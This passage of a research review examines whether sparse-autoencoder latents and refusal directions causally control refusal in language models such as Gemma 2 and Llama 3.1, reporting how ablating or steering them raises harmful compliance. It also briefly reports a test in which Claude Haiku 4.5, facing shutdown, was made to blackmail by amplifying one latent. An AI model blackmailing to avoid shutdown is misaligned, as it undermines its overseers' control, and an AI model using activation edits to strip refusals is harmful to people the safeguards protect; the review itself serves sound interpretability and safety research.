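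Luo and colleagues then repeated the comparison with all interventions at the same layer. They also tested a version of the direction restricted to the span of the ablated latents' decoder vectors. The table shows the rate of coherent harmful compliance according to Llama Guard, with a second judge's result in brackets.

| Relative change $\delta$ | Ablated latents | Direction, same layer | Direction restricted to the latents' space |
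|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 13.5% (13.7%) | 17.0% (16.4%) | 14.2% (14.0%) |
| 0.20 | 16.3% (14.9%) | 22.1% (20.3%) | 20.0% (15.7%) |
| 0.31 | 20.9% (14.5%) | 49.6% (38.2%) | 41.4% (29.1%) |

The advantage reversed. At the smallest change, the latents and the restricted direction had effects too similar to tell apart. At the largest, the direction had more than twice the effect, and ablating the latents also reduced general ability more. By the second judge's count, ablating more latents brought no consistent gain.

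The restricted version kept 68% to 84% of the refusal direction's length, so the SAE had not simply missed that direction. A likelier reason is that each latent points only partly along it. Removing a latent that contributes a vector of length 1, at a cosine of 0.3 with the refusal direction, changes the activation by 1 but moves it only 0.3 along that direction. Ablation also can only reduce a latent to zero, whereas researchers can push the activation further along a direction.

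Latents still have a large advantage on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, of 30 to 38 points on Llama at matched size. Luo and colleagues compared latents only with the all-layer direction on these two models, so the flaw that produced the apparent advantage on Gemma 2 9B could explain some or all of the advantage here too.

### Incoherent text and disagreeing judges

The coherence check was necessary because Llama Guard rated some degenerate text as unsafe. When Luo and colleagues ablated their largest set of latents, only 31% of Gemma 2 9B's replies were coherent. One person read 30 of the incoherent replies that Llama Guard had rated unsafe, and all 30 were degenerate text with no harmful help. Of 30 coherent replies rated unsafe after a smaller ablation, 25 complied with the harmful request.

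The second judge, a classifier released with HarmBench, classifies replies by whether they carry out the request. It mostly agreed with Llama Guard on the larger models, but the two disagreed on Gemma 2 2B. After one ablation in that model, Llama Guard counted 47.7% of replies as coherent harmful compliance and the HarmBench classifier counted 0.8%. For steering along the direction in the same model, they gave 42.3% and 36.3%. The judges agreed on Llama 3.1 8B, which received prompts from the same source, so the prompts don't explain the gap.

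Gemma 2 2B also lost 44 to 50 points on GSM8K compared with steering along the direction. Luo and colleagues conclude that results from small models should not be extrapolated to larger ones. But model size may not be the whole explanation. Yeo and colleagues intervened on far fewer latents in the same model, and its GSM8K accuracy fell by only about two points. They had also found that ranking latents by closeness to the refusal direction, as Luo and colleagues did, worked badly on this model.

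Sparsity alone doesn't prevent damage to other abilities, even in the larger model. Ablating 1,600 random latents in Gemma 2 9B barely affected refusal or MMLU but cut GSM8K accuracy from 70% to 38%.

Luo and colleagues also compared amplifying latents with adding the refusal direction as ways to make Gemma 2 9B refuse prompts that it otherwise answered harmfully 91% of the time. Amplifying latents reduced harmful compliance to 17% at a relative change of 0.24, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 51%. Adding the refusal direction needed a larger change, 0.42, to reach 18%, and accuracy stayed at 68%. The drop in accuracy from amplifying latents agrees with the losses that O'Brien and colleagues saw in Phi-3. Luo and colleagues conclude that latents are the more surgical tool for removing a behaviour and directions are the better tool for adding one, but their same-layer results contradict the claim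 about removal.

### No single switch

Ablating latents one at a time had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the most refusal-aligned latent raised harmful compliance to at most 4%, and the average over the top-ranked latents was below 0.2%. Hundreds of latents each carry a small part of the refusal direction, so removing one leaves nearly all of it. The difference in activity between refused and answered prompts shrinks quickly down the ranking, from about half a standard deviation for the top 50 latents to almost nothing beyond rank 2,400. Larger ablations therefore add many latents that have little to do with refusal and may matter for something else.

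Testing latents one at a time can also miss some that matter, because refusal latents can be redundant. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found some that stay dormant unless earlier ones are suppressed.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Its refusal direction breaks down into latents for hedging, politeness, apology and other features of tone, but exactly one latent, which produces the opening word of the refusal, accounts for the direction's causal effect. The study compared refusals with wrong answers, not with harmful compliance, so what it calls "refusal" may be limited to how a reply begins.

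Luo and colleagues ranked latents on three prompt splits, and 671 of the top 800 appeared in all three, compared with about two expected by chance from a dictionary of 16,384. They see this as a stable core of refusal-aligned latents, which resembles the shared core that Joad and colleagues described across kinds of refusal. But all three rankings used the same SAE, so the decoder vectors were identical and only the refusal direction could vary. The overlap therefore mainly shows that different samples of prompts give much the same refusal direction. It doesn't show whether the latents are stable across SAE seeds.

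## Whether readable and stable latents drive behaviour

Researchers usually choose which latents to intervene on by finding those that are more active on refused than answered prompts, or on harmful than harmless prompts. Refusal studies seldom test how often this method finds latents that the model depends on. The best evidence on this question comes from studies of grammar, truth judgements and mathematics.

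### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions get worse. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe can find the same property along another. They therefore repeated the removal:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as a word's part of speech.
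2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure its predictions.

Removing so many directions could hurt the model's performance whatever the property is, so one control was to remove the same number of random directions. Another was to give the correct labels back to the model and retrain its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

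The table shows results for BERT, an older language model from Google, which predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words predicted after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 11% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 13% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92% | 32% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
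| Named entities | 94% | 86% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 59% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 59% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes could predict where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation. But the phrase-boundary result comes from a test in which BERT could see the words it had to predict. When the words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than random removal did.

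The large effects in the table are less reliable. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests with more precise methods, one of which removes a single difference in means per label. Removing grammatical relations this way lowered word prediction accuracy only to 79%, while random removal left it at 94%. Most of the original loss therefore came from damage to other information. They could not repeat the phrase-boundary tests because the data were unavailable, but the original method's tendency to remove too much can't explain why it found no effect there.

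Amnesic probing alone would not separate harmfulness from refusal and style. If the three always occur together in the training set, removing one removes all of them, and adding the labels back would not show that the other two were removed too.

### Latents that a probe weights and latents that change the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap among the SAE latents that make up a probe's direction. They told the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and had it label 1,600 factual statements "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction $w$ at layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They measured the model's answer by the margin $M$, its score for "True" minus its score for "False".

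They ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways:

$$\text{alignment}_i = |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{sensitivity}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}\right|\,\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector, $f_i$ is its value, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over statements. Alignment measures how much a change in the latent would move the probe's score, and sensitivity measures how much it would move the model's answer. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though just 0.6 would be expected by chance.

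Tiwari and colleagues then ablated latents by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. Ablating 16 latents near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so incoherent replies can't explain the flips.

The gap was smaller when they ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared latents then flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only latents 8.5%.

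A comparison of sets with 16 latents each complicates the paper's title:

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set from the probe, without using the model's sensitivity. They looked for a few latents whose actual contributions reproduce the probe's score, a method that accounts for how active each latent is. This set had nearly the same effect as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). They conclude that the failure is specific to ranking latents by decoder geometry.

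Activity probably also explains why sensitivity alone did badly. Yeo and colleagues' attribution estimate multiplies the derivative by the change in the latent's value, but the sensitivity ranking uses only the derivative. Ablating a latent with a derivative of 2 and a value of 0.1 changes the margin by about 0.2. Ablating one with a derivative of 0.5 and a value of 4 changes it by about 2, but the sensitivity ranking would put this second latent lower.

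In one test, ablation flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation therefore removed something that favours the answer "True" and did not make the model more honest. Ablating refusal latents could similarly suppress the opening words of a refusal without changing how the model assesses the request.

The study covers truth judgements in one model, at one layer and with one SAE. Its "five seeds" are resamples of the data, not retrained SAEs. It applies to harmfulness by analogy, since a refusal is a whole reply rather than one word.

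### Scores computed from activations alone

Guo, Li and Chen proved a more general result in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). Scores based only on activations and outputs generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose every prompt in a dataset produces an activation $(x_1, 0)$. A model that outputs $x_1$ and a model that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ give the same outputs on all of these prompts, so every correlation and probe weight is the same for both. But steering along $x_2$ has no effect on the first model and a large effect on the second.

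A gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in activation that the prompts never produce. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of ablating a latent by multiplying the gradient by the planned change in activation. Across four combinations of model and SAE, the predicted direction was correct in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had an effect. Linear probes were correct in only 17% to 35%, which is worse than guessing. This is probably in part because a probe at the final token predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt.

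In one example, which Guo and colleagues picked afterwards, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a standard method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

Gradients help only if researchers apply them to the right output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared three attribution methods on GPT-2's representation of positive and negative film reviews. For a small neural-network probe, the methods' rankings agreed much better with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the size of the measured steering effects (at most 0.28). But the methods explained the probe's score, while the interventions measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". This mismatch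 may explain why the methods did so much worse than the gradients in Guo and colleagues' work.

There may be no single set of latents that a probe relies on. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a logistic probe with weight penalties of different strengths. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but only about four of the 30 latents that mattered most without a penalty remained in the top 30 under the strongest penalty.

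The SAE may also lose what the probe detects. When Tiwari and colleagues applied a probe for test-cheating code to the SAE's reconstructions in a side test on Qwen3-8B, the probe kept only 26% of its margin. Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its classifications on reconstructions but almost none on the original activations. A failed ablation of this kind is weak evidence about the model, since the latents missed most of the signal.

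### Stable latents with no detectable effect

Seed stability does not guarantee that a latent affects behaviour either. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, presented at ICML 2026, Fujisawa and Kondo studied a Qwen3-4B model and a version of it trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They used crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from the activations of both models, to look for latents specific to one of them.

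Latents specific to one of the two models reappeared when Fujisawa and Kondo retrained the crosscoder from other seeds. But ablating these latents on 100 problems had no detectable task-specific effect compared with ablating random latents of matched magnitude. A test of this size can miss a small effect, so the latents may still have one.

Two controls suggest where such latents come from. In both, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders on the original model alone, using its activations for both sides of each pair:

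- With identical activations on the two sides, none of 12 crosscoders produced any "model-specific" latents.
- With activations from different halves of the data on each side, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many such latents as the comparison of the two real models, and these were about as stable across seeds.

The second control used only one model, but a difference between two samples of data was enough to produce stable latents that looked model-specific. The same could happen with SAEs for refusal if harmful and harmless training prompts differ consistently in length or phrasing.

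### A close match that is never active

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reported that most SAE latents had no causal effect in small models trained on artificial languages. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) investigated how a latent can have no causal effect even when its direction is correct. Bal's toy model compresses 32 known features into 8 numbers and represents 22 of them well. For each of those 22, Bal found the SAE latent with the closest decoder vector and checked whether that latent activated when only that feature was present.

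In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 latents (77%) never activated, compared with 2 of 22 (9%) in a well-trained one. Bal calls such latents causally inert, because ablating a latent that is already at zero changes nothing.

The abstract wrongly presents the 77% figure as a share of features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, the study's standard for a match. Only one of the 17 inert latents met that standard, so most were poor matches. In a later run, 18 features in the degraded SAE had a match by this standard, and 3 of those matches (17%) were inert. In the well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 were inert, as before.

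Both inert matches in the well-trained SAE had cosine similarities above 0.999. They involved pairs of features that the toy model stores in opposite directions. Let $u$ be the shared direction, and let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two features, so that the activation is $(a - b)\,u$. A latent with decoder vector $u$ then has the value

$$f = \max(0,\; a - b)$$

The latent is active when only the first feature is present and zero when only the second is. Its cosine similarity with the second feature is −1, but Bal's matching ignored the sign and counted this as a perfect match. Ablating the latent had no effect on the second feature, while pushing the latent to a negative value strongly raised that feature. A latent can therefore work for steering a feature even when it is useless for monitoring that feature.

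This could also be called a matching error, since the latent represents the first feature. Another latent pointing the opposite way might represent the second feature, and Bal's procedure would miss it because it keeps only the closest match. Keeping track of signs matters because a researcher who picks the latent closest to the refusal direction and ignores the sign could end up with one that is active on requests the model answers.

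Bal also tried the method on a released GPT-2 SAE. With a looser standard of 0.5, only 7 of 83 concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

### Predicting which latents steer

Researchers usually describe a latent by the texts that activate it most and the output words it promotes. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, an informal research note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) show that latents with similar descriptions can have different effects. They studied latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.

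Two of these latents were active on "green" when a model was asked the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second changed nothing. The second latent connected mainly to later latents for numerical colour codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, suppressing this latent changed the answer to the code for blue. Whether a model uses a latent can therefore depend on the prompt.

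To measure connections, Goel and colleagues combined the weights between two latents with statistics on how often both are active. They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the effective one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the effective latent} - 1}{\text{number of latents} - 1}$$

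so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5. With only the most activating texts, the model scored 0.457. Adding the connections improved this to 0.381, and adding the promoted words as well brought it to 0.355. This is a modest gain on a small test.

The note also gives an example more relevant to safety, a test scenario in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused to blackmail. Of several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Amplifying that latent made the model blackmail, but amplifying the others did not.

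Across whole dictionaries, too, a clear description is a weak guide to how well latents steer a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared 90 SAEs on three models. It measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description. Its steering score combined how strongly the concept appeared in the output, how fluent the output was and how well it followed the instruction.

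Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.298 between the two scores, which means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The association was strongest for the SAEs with the fewest active latents. It disappeared when they selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next token, a method that also improved steering. These results are averages over SAEs, so they do not measure how well a description predicts the effect of any single latent.

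### Stability and use are separate properties

Each combination of stability and use has at least one example:

| | Ablation has a clear effect | Ablation has little or no detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stable across seeds | Gerasimov and colleagues: groups of stable latents in GPT-2 | Fujisawa and Kondo: latents specific to one model of a pair, tested on mathematics |
| Unstable across seeds | Delisle and Tan: most of the 50 latents whose removal hurts predictions most | Gerasimov and colleagues: groups of unstable latents in GPT-2 |

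The cells are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different models and measured different behaviours. The label "used" is also somewhat too strong for the latents in Delisle and Tan's study, since removing them does damage mainly by disturbing one dominant direction.

A latent's stability doesn't imply that it affects behaviour, or vice versa, because the two depend on different parts of the system. An ordinary SAE learns only from activations at its own layer, so its training loss doesn't depend on what later layers do. If someone replaced the later layers, training on the same activations would produce the same latents with the same stability, but the effect of ablating a latent could change completely because it depends on how later layers respond. A direction that varies a lot in the activations can therefore get a stable latent even if nothing later in the model responds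 to it.

Latents can also affect behaviour without being stable across runs. Different runs may cover the same space with different latents, and ablating any of these latents can change the output if later layers respond to positions in that space.

One proposed remedy is to train SAEs "end to end", which *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* describes as a way to make them learn about the model rather than the dataset. This training uses the model's later layers, but researchers would still need to test stability and causal effects separately.

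### What a convincing test would require

A convincing test would combine the seed comparison outlined earlier for refusal latents with prompts that vary harmfulness, refusal and style separately. It could run as follows:

1. Write each request in blunt and gentle versions, and pair harmful requests with harmless ones that have similar wording. Run the model on all of them until each of the four groups contains both refused and answered requests.
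2. Train the SAEs for the seed comparison with chat data in the training text, and check that the reconstructions preserve the probe signals under study.
3. On half of the requests, select latents for each concept with comparisons that hold the other two concepts fixed. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the output as well as by their activity.
4. On the other half, ablate and amplify each set, its same-sign matches from other seeds and the control sets.

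Studies should routinely report how stable latents are across random seeds, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends. Testing whole sets of latents matters because single refusal latents can have almost no effect, as Luo and colleagues found.

The refusal rate alone can't identify a concept, since changing any of the three might change it. The experiment needs a separate measure for each, such as a question about harm like the one in the reply inversion task, the refusal rate, and a question about how bluntly the request is worded. Latents that each represent one concept should produce this pattern:

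| Latents ablated | Answer about harm | Refusal | Answer about wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | changes | falls for harmful requests, if harmfulness drives refusal | unchanged |
| Refusal | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
| Style | unchanged | falls for blunt requests, if wording drives refusal | changes |

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, give a small example of latents whose ablation mainly affects refusals of one category of prompt. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" Gemma 2 9B initially refused all prompts of both kinds. Ablating 250 latents selected for harmful requests reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55% but did not change refusals of questions about the model. Ablating 250 latents selected for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions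 to 35% and refusals of harmful requests to 95%. Ablating random latents had no effect.

But the two kinds of prompt differ in topic and wording as well as harmfulness, so the experiment separates two categories of refusal and doesn't separate harmfulness from refusal or style. The result also depends on how responses are measured. According to a language-model judge, ablating the latents for questions about the model mostly turned formal refusals into evasive answers, with little change in what the model disclosed.

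Random controls should be about as active as the selected latents, since ablating inactive ones does nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes a suitable control, 20 random sets matched for how often and how strongly their latents are active. On one task, ablating nine selected latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the matched sets left it at 93.6% on average. Latents selected for the other two concepts would be another control. Amplification strength also needs a limit, because in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, one random direction partly broke refusal when its strength exceeded the length of the activation.

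Researchers should also check what the ablation removed. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention by its completeness $C$, how fully it changes the target property, and its selectivity $S$, how well it preserves other properties:

$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

An intervention that does nothing has $S = 1$ and $C = 0$, so its reliability $R$ is 0. If ablating "harmfulness" gives $C = 0.9$ but also removes half of the information about style, so that $S = 0.5$, then $R \approx 0.64$. As before, computing these scores for harmfulness, refusal and style requires probes trained on prompts that vary the three separately.

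Finally, each group needs enough prompts. If two groups have refusal rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 31 percentage points with 20 independent prompts per group and about 10 points with 200. Testing the same prompts with and without ablation usually narrows the margin, but a latent that changes the refusal rate by a few points could still appear to have no effect in a small study.
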